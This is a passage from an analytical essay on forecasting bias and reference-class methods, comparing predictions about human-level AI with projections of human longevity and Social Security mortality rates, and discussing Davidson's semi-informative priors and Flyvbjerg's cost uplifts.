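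AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compared forecasters' ages with the number of years until they expected AI. If everybody predicted AI for the year of their own death, each extra year of age would shorten the expected wait by about a year, and the correlation would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in expected waits.

These tests are weaker than they look, mainly because human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts points out that the law should apply much more strongly to uploading or the singularity. The collection also mixes people who hope for AI with people who fear it and so have no reason to want it in their lifetimes. A hopeful 35-year-old could predict the breakthrough at any time in the next 45 years and still expect to benefit, so wishful thinking among the young might not show up in the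 correlation.

Forecasts about ageing would make a better test, since a treatment could extend the forecaster's own life. Nobody appears to have run such a test. The two best-known forecasters are far too small a sample, but they illustrate how a test could compare forecast dates with forecasters' ages. Aubrey de Grey, born in 1963, would be about 68 to 73 at the dates he gave in 2006, and 78 at his latest date of 2041. Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 84 at his date of 2032.

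If the law holds for these forecasters, their predicted dates should stop moving later as those dates approach the end of a normal lifespan. If de Grey still says "about 15 years" in 2036, his date will be 2051, when he would be 88, and the law will look wrong in his case. A proper test would involve asking many people of different ages for their forecasts in private. Even if the forecasts showed no link with age, that would not rule out wishful thinking, because someone who wants to save other people's lives has reason to hope for an early date at any age.

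### Experiments on wishful forecasting

Outside technology, preferences and expectations are usually correlated. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. But some people back a candidate because they think he will win, and others may know something about a candidate that affects both whom they prefer and whom they expect to win. Similarly, someone might become enthusiastic about AI after concluding that it is near. To show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it, researchers have to vary what people want.

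Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments that test whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it more. In the earliest, from 1951, children drew from packs of cards after learning what share of each pack were picture cards. A picture card won a point in some packs and lost one in others. When 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Undergraduates in a 1953 version showed a much smaller difference, 61% against 48% across all the packs.

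Across 12 groups totaling 841 adults, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If 40% of people would predict an outcome they didn't want, about 60% would predict it if they wanted it.

The effect disappeared when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence. In nine groups, with 286 people in total, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Experiments on more realistic events, such as darts matches and quizzes, found a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations among 409 people. That average is probably too high, because two other experiments that found no clear effect were reported in too little detail for the reviewers to include.

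Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people who know half the cards are pictures answer "50%" when asked for a probability, but guess the outcome they want when they have to say yes or no. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five further experiments that supported this explanation.

Kurzweil's date of 2032 resembles a yes-or-no prediction, while de Grey's even odds are a probability. If the laboratory results apply here, hope should distort Kurzweil's kind of forecast more. They may not apply, because the card players in the experiments knew the true odds, which nobody knows for defeating ageing. The reviewers also argue that people let their wishes influence their answers less when they expect someone to check those answers, but nobody can check a forecast for 2041 for many years.

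A 1999 experiment suggests how hope might affect forecasts when the odds are unclear. Participants judged a contestant's chances in a ten-round estimation contest, and stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won. The prize did not affect the judgments of people who knew nothing about the contest so far. Among people who had heard that the contestant won the first round, those who stood to gain from a victory rated it more likely. Hope may therefore act mainly on how people interpret evidence, and both AI and ageing research produce plenty of ambiguous evidence.

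Laboratory prizes are small, so people may care too little about them for hope to affect their forecasts. Massey, Simmons and Armor therefore studied fans of American football in *Hope Over Experience* (2011). The 386 fans in the final sample predicted the results of each week's games during the 17-week 2008 season. They could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and the best forecaster each week won a $50 gift card.

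Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after accounting for the bookmakers' forecasts, the quality of the teams and the fans' familiarity with them. The bias was largest in close games. When the bookmakers gave a fan's favourite team a 50% chance, the fan predicted a win about 70% of the time.

Over the season the fans got better at telling which games their favourite team would win, but they were no less biased after four months of weekly results, which is far more feedback than technology forecasters get.

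Fans choose their own teams, so the study was not a randomised experiment. Some fans may also have predicted wins out of loyalty without expecting them. Half of the fans rated how much they wanted their team to win each week, and those who wanted a win more were more likely to predict one. That is useful evidence, but they gave the ratings after making their predictions, so confidently predicting a win could have led them to report a stronger wish for it.

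Neither work fully applies to people who build the technology they forecast. Krizan and Windschitl excluded studies in which people could influence the outcome, because a runner who wants to win will prepare harder and has good reason to be more confident. Someone who wants a treatment for ageing may likewise work on one or fund it. Some of an enthusiast's optimism could therefore be justified, especially if they run a large company.

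AI Impacts proposed a more direct check on AI forecasters: whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar check using a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Those who expected AI to have a better long-run effect on humanity gave slightly earlier dates, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Years since a first degree, used as a stand-in for age, made no clear difference either, and only the wording of the question did. A single survey could have missed a modest effect, but it should have shown a strong link between hope and early dates.

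### Who joins, who speaks and who gets paid

The largest known gap among AI forecasters is between people who work on general intelligence, whose median date was 2033, and other AI researchers, whose median was 18 years later. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that the gap was about five years between the forecasters in each group who gave the earliest dates, and at least sixty years between those who gave the latest.

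Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three possible causes. The planning fallacy might shorten every horizon by the same fraction, making the gap between the groups small for early dates and large for late ones. Selection could produce much the same pattern, because people who expect late dates would seldom join the field. Expertise might narrow the range of dates or rule out dates that insiders know to be wrong. Grace found that all three explanations roughly fitted the data. With only 13 general-AI researchers and 16 others, the shapes of the curves could not show which was right.

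AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argued that some selection bias was almost inevitable but probably no larger than the gaps between groups, and so judged that published predictions were too early by something on the order of decades. That judgment now looks doubtful. In 2022, machine-learning researchers as a whole expected most of the milestones that AI soon reached to come later than they did, so the people working on general intelligence may have known something that others didn't. However, human-level AI has not arrived, and if it arrives well after 2033, that would still support the selection argument.

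Public attention cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears in surveys. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey of several groups of experts in which the combined median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Participants from conferences on general AI gave the earliest dates. People who attend such conferences are a selected group even when they answer anonymously.

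Selective attention still skews the public record toward early forecasts. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others won't, so anyone who collects predictions from the books will find only dates before 2050. Collectors can add to this bias. Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

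The computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were a less selected group. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that none of them chose five years for adult-level AI and only one chose ten. Two years earlier, *Life* magazine had attributed a forecast of three to eight years to Marvin Minsky, who denied making it. Based on surveys and public statements as a whole, AI Impacts estimates that publicity moves the median date by less than a decade.

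If money shaped beliefs throughout the AI industry, people who work in it should forecast earlier dates than others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals on its expert panel. Murphy and colleagues note that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they did not answer hastily. But Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the most prominent AI leaders expect much faster progress than the panel does.

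That pattern suggests that any effect of money is strongest among the few people who speak for companies to investors and the press. But those people also see coming systems before anyone else does. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this access and their good record on recent progress make it wrong to dismiss them, and guesses that their forecasts may be only a few years too early.

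Comparing what leaders say in public with what they tell colleagues would be more informative. The biologist Judith Campisi made such a comparison for longevity when she said that de Grey wore "two hats", but that was only her impression.

### Fear and reputation

Many of the people who give the earliest AI dates fear the result. Lifland and his colleagues, for example, thought their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was too urgent to delay. Anthropic sells AI, and its head has written hopefully about doubling the human lifespan. The company expects AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. The milestones differ, but hopeful and fearful forecasters have named nearly the same year, so hope for the technology can't be the only source of early dates.

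Selection could still explain why the worried group forecasts early dates. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career trying to prevent it. People also talk more about a danger the closer they think it is, so early forecasts get more attention among pessimists too.

Fear might also affect judgement directly. Krizan and Windschitl note that people sometimes avoid overstating their chances because they don't want to be disappointed. For somebody who fears AI, preparing for the worst would mean expecting it soon. The 2019 survey does not support this idea. Researchers who knew more about AI safety gave, if anything, later dates, though the difference was again unclear.

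Slow progress embarrasses de Grey, but sceptics also have reputations at stake. Brooks and Gary Marcus publicly score their own predictions, and Jay Olshansky has defended the same limit on life expectancy since 1990, so fast progress would embarrass all three.

Massey and colleagues cite earlier research in which people convinced themselves that their failed predictions had been "almost right". De Grey may have done this when he blamed missing funds, and Brooks may have done it when he counted language models as the successor to deep learning that he had predicted. But a public record can also make forecasters more careful, because others can see their mistakes. Brooks conceded that his prediction about space tourism had failed before anyone could have forced him to. Nobody seems to have compared what sceptics say in public with what they would bet in private, so the strength of this motive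 is as uncertain as the strength of hope.

### Official motives

Official forecasters also have a reason to prefer forecasts of shorter lives, which make a pension programme look cheaper. In June 2026 the US Social Security Trustees projected higher death rates than they had a year earlier. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, called the change unpersuasive and noted that it improved the programme's 75-year balance by 0.09% of taxable payroll.

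The new figures put American life expectancy even further below the projections of the Congressional Budget Office and the Census Bureau. Munnell adds that other rich countries do much better, which suggests the United States has room to improve, and that weight-loss drugs might help it catch up. She considers the mortality change and a new assumption of faster productivity growth unreasonable, and says they hide the full effect of lower birth rates and immigration.

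The Social Security Administration's actuaries say they left the long-run rates of mortality improvement unchanged. New data on deaths and population account for 0.03 of the 0.09 percentage points. The other 0.06 came from adding 2024 to the years they use to calculate recent trends, which had previously ended at 2019.

Choosing those years took judgement, so the explanation does not rule out a motive. The actuaries' other choices make a strong motive less likely. Since 2021 they have excluded the worst pandemic years from their trends, although including those deaths would probably have made the programme look cheaper. In the 2026 report the Trustees also cut the expected number of children per woman from 1.90 to 1.75. Together, the changes to birth-rate projections worsened the balance by 0.35% of payroll, almost four times as much as the mortality changes improved it.

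The old birth-rate assumption is a better example of possible wishful thinking. American women were having about 1.6 children each by 2020, but the Trustees still assumed in their 2025 report that the rate would rise to 1.90, which would mean more future workers paying taxes. Even the new assumption is well above the Congressional Budget Office's 1.53. But forecasters without a financial motive also wait too long to accept that a trend has changed, as European demographers did with life expectancy.

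Munnell may be right that the mortality projection is too pessimistic. Comparing it with other agencies' projections cannot establish that, because those could be wrong instead. The Trustees' past mistakes don't consistently fit the motive either. Their projections in the 1980s overestimated older women's life expectancy, which made the programme look more expensive than it was.

### From a motive to an error

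The number of years by which a known bias shifts a forecast depends on how far off the forecast date is. Suppose hope adds 20 percentage points to a forecaster's probability, about as much as it added to the football fans' predictions in close games. Someone who in 2026 would otherwise have given a technology a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 now gives it 70%. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the date by which they give it even odds moves from 2050 to about 2040. For someone whose unbiased date was 2034, the same bias moves it only to about 2031. If hope affects probabilities as little as it did in the card experiments, neither date moves noticeably.

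A forecast's error also depends on the forecaster's other mistakes. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists and climate specialists both expected faster progress in their fields than superforecasters did, which made the AI specialists more accurate and the climate specialists less accurate. Hope or selection could explain why both groups expected faster progress, but someone who knew only that they cared about their fields could not have told which group was too optimistic.

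## How much does the choice of reference class decide?

Knowing that forecasters have a motive doesn't tell an outsider how far off their dates are. The outsider can instead set aside the forecasters' reasons and check how often similar things have happened before. The set of past cases is the *reference class*, and there are usually several to choose from. Across four defensible choices, the projected fall in older Americans' death rates over the next 25 years ranges from 7% to 36%. For human-level AI by 2036, one simple formula gives a probability between 14% and 71%, depending on what counts as an attempt.

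### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo called this approach the *outside view* in 1993. Their example was a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. His own estimate had been as short as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

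The outside view worked well here because the expert knew of several earlier teams that had attempted nearly the same task. There is no comparable set of cases for human-level AI or a cure for ageing, since neither has ever been achieved.

Even for ordinary events, the choice of reference class is rarely obvious. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and that every major theory of probability requires a choice among them. For example, a 70-year-old American woman might want to know how fast death rates have been falling for people like her. According to the Social Security Administration, death rates between 2009 and 2024 fell by 0.69% a year among women aged 65 to 84, by 0.49% among all women over 65, and by 0.41% among women of every age. She belongs to all three groups. The narrowest group resembles her most, but if she keeps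 narrowing it by illness, income and town, it will soon have too few people to give a reliable rate.

### Which years count as the past?

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend also has to choose which years to use. The table projects forward four past rates of improvement in mortality among Americans aged 65 and over. The rates come from the Social Security Administration's 2026 figures, which differ slightly from those it published in 2015 when it checked its past projections. If death rates fall by a fraction r each year, after 25 years they will be (1 − r)²⁵ times their starting level. For a yearly fall of 0.57%, that is 0.9943²⁵, or about 0.87.

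| Base period | Yearly fall in death rates | Fall after 25 years | Same risk as someone younger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1999 | 0.29% | 7% | 0.8 years |
| 2009–2024 | 0.57% | 13% | 1.5 years |
| 1900–2024 | 0.77% | 18% | 2.0 years |
| 1999–2009 | 1.80% | 36% | 4.8 years |

The last column uses the rule that an adult's risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. The difference between the top and bottom rows is very large for a pension fund. The Trustees project a fall of 0.74% a year from 2024 to 2050, or about 17% over 25 years, which is close to the result from the long-run average.

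The choice of years hardly matters for longevity escape velocity, because death rates would have to fall by about 10% a year, or 93% over 25 years, and none of the four periods comes near that. But there was no treatment for ageing in those periods, so they show only what medicine achieves without one.

Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter, who devised the standard extrapolation model, long recommended starting it in 1900. In 2015 they suggested 1950, which gives somewhat faster improvement among the old. In 2003, a panel advising the Trustees had already argued for 1950. Waldron explains that the panel thought death rates had fallen more evenly across ages since 1950 and that earlier data on the very old were unreliable. Another argument for 1950 is that heart disease and cancer were already the leading causes of death, as they are today. But starting in 1950 gives more weight to the rapid gains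 of 1968 to 1982, which may have been a one-off.

Death rates at 65 and over fell by 0.91% a year between 1950 and 2000. For 1900 to 2000, fitting a line through all the years gives 0.84% a year, but comparing only the first and last years gives 0.73%, because the decline slowed at the end of the century. The averaging method therefore matters almost as much as the starting year.

Later data slightly favour starting the average in 1950. Between 1999 and 2024, death rates in this age group fell by about 23%. The average from 1950 would have predicted a fall of 20%, and the averages from 1900 a fall of 17% or 19%. All three predictions were too low, and a single 25-year test is weak evidence for the later start.

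A forecast that used other rich countries as its reference class did much worse. In 2002 the researcher Kevin White assumed that life expectancy in rich countries would converge and forecast 83.3 years for the United States in 2030. The Trustees, who relied on American data, forecast 79.5 in their 2004 report. American life expectancy is about 78.9 years in 2026, so it would have to rise by more than four years by 2030 to match White's forecast. White's choice was sensible, since rich countries use much the same medicines, but Americans' health fell further behind that of people in other rich countries.

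The choice of years can even change the estimate of a supposed biological limit. With data from 1900 to 1976, James Fries's method gives a maximum average life expectancy of 81.1 years, which Japanese women have long since passed. With data from 1956 to 1976, it gives 89.1 years.

### Is ageing a biological limit or a repair problem?

Social Security's actuaries accept that simple extrapolation may work for worker productivity, because technology has no apparent limit. They argue that human mortality is different because biology limits it. The greatest verified age is still 122, and the average lifespan has risen much more than the maximum.

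That argument is reasonable for people over 110, but most Americans die decades earlier, so a limit near 122 is weak evidence about death rates at 75. The argument also has only a small effect on the actuaries' own projection, in which death rates at 65 and over fall almost as fast as they have since 1900.

Aubrey de Grey would reject the comparison, because he considers ageing a technical problem. His theory treats the body as a machine that accumulates damage, which puts people in the same class as vintage cars. Mechanics keep those cars running for a century by replacing parts as they fail. The analogy shows that a machine can outlast its intended life without a redesign. But nobody designed the body, and doctors can't switch it off or simply order a spare part, as mechanics can with a car. The class also gives no basis for predicting a date, because it doesn't show how long people take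 to learn to repair something new.

The choice of reference class can settle the question in advance. Sceptics can point to failed remedies for ageing, such as antioxidants, but that class has a success rate of zero by definition. The class of "repairable machines" has the opposite fault, since it contains only things that people have already learned to repair.

A fairer class would include both successes and failures. One candidate is all attempts to reduce a major cause of death, which include antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and many failures. Another is all attempts to lengthen the lives of normal mice. Many of those have worked, but no treatment begun in middle age has come close to adding a year. Neither class includes an attempt that stopped ageing. The mouse experiments are more relevant to de Grey's forecast because they targeted lifespan itself, and their results suggest that some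 gain is likely but a large one is not.

### Laplace's rule

If something has never happened, its past frequency is zero, but a forecast of zero is usually too confident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a way round this in his *rule of succession*. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all chances between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is

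1 / (n + 2)

This is the success rate a forecaster would calculate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, defined as programs that do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. Researchers founded the field in 1956, so by 2020 they had failed for 64 years, and the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%, leaving a 20% chance of success by 2036.

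The rule has absurd implications, even though it looks objective. It would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

The choice of trial affects the answer even more. When Davidson counted each researcher's year of work as a trial, the chance of success by 2036 rose from 20% to 71%. With so many trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance roughly equal to the share of the work up to 2036 that had not yet been done in 2020. In a fast-growing field, that share is more than half whenever the forecast is made.

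### Davidson's semi-informative priors

To fix this, Davidson kept the rule but replaced the 50% starting chance with one drawn from several reference classes. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson called the result a *semi-informative prior*, a starting estimate that uses some general knowledge but no evidence about how capable AI already is.

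| Reference class | Implied chance in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
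| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson listed 11 successes for the class at the top of the table, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for having picked successes. Davidson used the high-impact technologies to check for overconfidence. The starting chance would be too high if the same reasoning, applied to ten technologies, predicted a revolution every few years. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but proving a theorem seemed least like building a general intelligence.

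Davidson settled on about 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first century of work. After 64 years of failure, the chance of failing for another 16 is 363/379, so the chance of success by 2036 is about 4%.

Davidson redefined a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years to account for the size of the research effort. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each calendar year contained about 2.5 times as many trials as in a typical field. That turns 64 past failures into about 159 and the 16 remaining trials into about 40. The chance of success by 2036 becomes 40/498, or 8%.

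The third definition was a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to train an AI system. Computing power was growing faster than the workforce, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more, so the chance rose again.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
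| A 1% increase in training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the definitions, gave a 10% weight to AI of this kind being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of it being developed by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The plausible range for 2036 was 1% to 18%.

These calculations also show that decades of failure are weaker evidence than sceptics often assume. Sixty-four years of failure cut Laplace's yearly chance of success from 1/2 to 1/66, but Davidson's only from 1/300 to 1/364. A forecaster who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few unsuccessful decades. Very low forecasts must therefore come mainly from the starting estimate, so sceptics need to defend that estimate.

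One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method, called it useless because a "first trial" for general intelligence has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson's method partly answers this. The figure of 1/300 restates a 25% chance over a century, and the length of a trial then makes almost no difference. Davidson also tested models in which AI needs several breakthroughs in sequence. They gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about 50 years they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. The choice between years, workers and computing is still a matter of judgement, and it can change the central estimate by a factor of nearly four.

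### How the numbers look now

The forecast for 2036 is still unresolved. Davidson calculated in advance that if AI of this kind had not arrived by 2025, the chance of its arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. It did not arrive by 2025, but many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier because of what AI can now do.

Davidson's later work shows how much that kind of evidence matters. The 2023 update of Bio Anchors gave a date of about 2043, while the 2021 prior had given a 20% chance by 2100. These results don't conflict, because the prior leaves out progress on purpose. But anyone who used it as a complete forecast would have ignored the best evidence available.

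One input to Davidson's cautious case is already out of date. The case assumes that between 2020 and 2036 the price of computing falls a hundredfold and spending on the largest training run rises from about $4.6 million to $100 million, which together would multiply the computation in the largest run by about 2,200. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, 3.6 times a year, that increase takes only six years.

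The base rate for mathematical conjectures has held up less well. At 1/170 a year, a given conjecture had about a 0.6% chance of being settled in 2026. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI had released AI-written solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems in October 2026 alone. The base rate was based on what human mathematicians had achieved, so it stopped being useful once machines could do the work.

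A reader of the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post announcing Davidson's work, suggested that the prior should also work for longevity escape velocity. If serious work began with de Grey's first forecast in 2004 and the starting chance is again 1/300, then after 22 years of failure the chance of success in the 15 years to 2041 is 15/336, or about 4%. Starting chances of 1/1000 and 1/100 give 1% and 11%. De Grey gives about 50%, so he needs strong evidence that his programme is much closer to success than a typical ambitious project, and the mouse results so far don't provide it.

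A sceptic might say that people have sought eternal life since antiquity, so the count of failures should start thousands of years ago. Davidson considered the same objection for AI, because people have always tried to automate their work. Starting the count in 5000 BC cut the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 0.2%. But ancient societies made very little technological progress in a year, and when Davidson weighted each year by the pace of progress, the estimate rose to about 3%. One of Davidson's reviewers suggested a class of extremely hard ancient ambitions, which included immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon, the last of which has been achieved.

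### When "outside view" means a favourite analogy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that people now call almost anything an "outside view". His list includes extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction, and adjusting a date by intuition to offset a suspected bias. He had seen people call Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model both an outside view and its opposite, an inside view. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.

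Kokotajlo mainly objects that these other methods get undeserved credibility from research on forecasting. That research supports using statistics from closely similar cases, but not dismissing superhuman AI because the idea is strange, or choosing one historical parallel and calling it a base rate. Someone had told him that forecasters must rely on the outside view for an AI takeoff, a rapid rise to superhuman ability, because nobody has ever seen one. He replied that this was backwards, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

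Some readers answered that the term still usefully distinguishes looking for patterns in past events from reasoning about how something works. They have a point, but a forecaster can keep that distinction and still say which pattern they are using. Kokotajlo does not object to reference classes and cites Davidson's four as a proper use of them.

Stating several classes makes a forecast easier to challenge. A reader who thinks Davidson weighted successful fields of science too heavily can change that one number and see the effect. Without other evidence, the range of 1% to 18% also rules out both near-certainty and a one-in-a-million chance, whereas a single analogy sets no such limits. But Davidson chose the classes and their weights by judgement, and thought others might reasonably differ by a factor of three or more on the numbers drawn from them. The four classes could also all be wrong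 in the same direction if they leave out the same evidence.

### What makes one class better than another

The cases in a good reference class share the mechanism that will produce the outcome being forecast. Deaths from heart disease between 1950 and 2000 are a fair guide to deaths from it in the next decade, because doctors still use many of the same treatments, but a poor guide to the effects of a drug that slows ageing, which would work differently. A superficial match can mislead, as it did when Cotra judged progress in AI methods mainly from an old image-recognition task.

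A forecaster can test a reference class by checking whether the new case differs from its members more than they differ from one another. If it does, the class provides only an analogy, which is weaker evidence. The test is too easy to pass when the class is very loose. Farming, steam power and computers have so little in common that almost any invention would fit among them, and for the same reason their average is a poor guide to the next one.

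A measured trend is usually a better basis for a forecast than a count of successes and failures. Davidson says the semi-informative method is less useful when forecasters can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip. AI forecasters had few such measures in 2021 but now have several, including METR's time horizons. Longevity researchers can measure gains in mouse lifespan against the LEV Foundation's stated target.

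Forecasters should also choose the reference class before they see what it implies. Someone who calculates the results for both 1982–1999 and 1999–2009 before choosing can pick the period that better supports the pension policy they prefer. Lee and Carter had good reasons for moving their starting year to 1950, but they changed it after decades of forecasts from 1900, so an outsider should check the results from both starting years.

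Davidson proposed testing the semi-informative method by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the century, applying the method to each, and comparing the probabilities with what happened. The list would have to come from documents written at the time, because a list compiled today would leave out most of the technologies that never arrived.

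## Which corrections improve the forecasts?

Few of the usual corrections would have improved both the longevity and the AI forecasts. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years works only while forecasters keep making the same error, and in both fields the direction of the error has changed. Using long-run averages has improved forecasts of death rates, where recent trends kept reversing, but similar caution made AI forecasts worse. The main exception is wider ranges, which would have helped in both fields but made the forecasts less precise.

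### Adding a fixed number of years

The International Monetary Fund's *Seven billion reasons to worry* (2012) warned that 20-year forecasts of life expectancy had been too low by three years on average. It argued that, given those errors, there was a good chance people would again live longer than expected. The obvious correction was to add three years to official 20-year forecasts.

A British forecast provides a test. In 2012, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) expected life expectancy to rise by 0.18 years per year until 2047, according to the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. The table adds gains at that pace to the actual figure for 2012, 80.8 years. The IMF's three years applied to a 20-year horizon, so the third column adds only a proportionate share of them.

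| Year | ONS pace from 2012 | With the IMF correction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| 2023 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 81.0 |

The correction would have more than doubled the error for 2019 and nearly doubled it for 2023. The pandemic explains part of the 2023 shortfall but none of the 2019 shortfall.

The same pace would have taken life expectancy to about 87 in 2047. ONS (2025) now projects 82.1 for men and 85.7 for women in that year, or about 84 for both sexes together. The statisticians have therefore lowered their forecast by about three years, as much as the IMF's correction would have raised it. Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy projections* reports a larger cut in projected cohort life expectancy, about five and a half years since 2010 for children born in 2023.

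The *2022-based population projections* from the Government Actuary's Department describe a pattern of projected life expectancy falling in each round since 2012, although the latest round raised the figure for women in 2047 by 0.1 years. Subtracting three years from British projections now would repeat the IMF's mistake in the opposite direction.

A fixed correction would have failed for AI too. Nearly all the AI predictions made before 2016 that can be scored named dates that were too early. Correcting for this by adding 20 years to the dates in the 2016 survey of AI researchers would have moved the median date for AI to prove publishable theorems from 2066 to 2086, making it about 60 years too late instead of about 40.

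### Asking an outside panel

About every four years, a panel of outside experts reviews the US Social Security Trustees' assumptions. The panels have repeatedly urged the Trustees to assume that death rates at 65 and over will fall faster. The table uses the Social Security Administration's figures. A panel in 2003 also recommended a faster decline.

| Panel | Panel's yearly fall | Trustees' yearly fall at the time | Years it applies to |
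|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.99% | 0.50% | About 2023–2073 |
| 2007 | 1.00% | 0.68% | 2031–2081 |
| 2011 | 1.26% | 0.66% | 2035–2085 |
| 2015 | 0.86% | 0.63% | 2039–2089 |
| 2019 | 0.87% | 0.63% | 2043–2093 |

Death rates in this age group fell by 1.80% a year from 1999 to 2009 and by 0.57% a year from 2009 to 2024. Nobody can score the recommendations yet, because even the earliest applies to a period that has barely begun. But these rates show how well each recommendation would have worked as a forecast of the years that followed it.

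The outside panels did much better than the Trustees in one comparison and much worse in the other. Death rates fell by 23% between 1999 and 2024. The 1999 panel's rate of decline would have given a fall of 22%, and the Trustees' rate would have given 12%. Between 2009 and 2024, death rates fell by 8%. The 2011 panel's rate would have given 17%, and the Trustees' rate would have given 9%.

The 1999 panel had just seen 17 years of slow progress but refused to treat the slow pace as permanent. The 2011 panel recommended the highest rate of any panel, just after a decade of unusually fast progress. The next two panels recommended much lower rates.

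Munnell chaired the 2015 review panel and describes its work in *Social Security Technical Panel Concludes Trustees Assumption Reasonable* (2015). The panel called the Trustees' methods reasonable but projected that people reaching 65 in 2090 would live another 25.3 years on average, compared with the Trustees' 23.6. The panels' agreement on faster improvement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because they all studied much the same death records and could read earlier panels' reports.

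The 2019 panel more usefully suggested assuming little or no improvement in the near term and moving slowly towards a faster long-run rate. Death rates at all ages fell by only about 0.4% a year between 2019 and 2024, partly because of the pandemic, which the panel could not have foreseen. But forecasting the next decade separately from the distant future would have helped in every period since 1982.

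Outside review has a mixed record in AI as well. Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model assumed too little progress in AI methods. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters gave AI an even lower chance than the specialists did of winning an olympiad gold medal, which it later won.

### Uplifts from past projects

Road and rail planners have tested a correction based on data from finished projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. It also found that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

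Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, proposed judging a new project's budget by the spread of cost overruns on similar finished projects. Planners then add an *uplift*, a percentage that depends on how much risk of an overrun they will accept. For a rail project, adding 40% leaves a 50% risk of going over budget. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a £4 billion railway, where that uplift is £1.6 billion and adding £2.7 billion instead would cut the risk to 10%. The method raises the best guess and widens the range around it.

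Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The promoters had added 25% to a basic cost of £255 million, for a total of about £319 million. Data from 46 comparable rail projects suggested that this was too little. A 40% uplift would have raised the total to £357 million.

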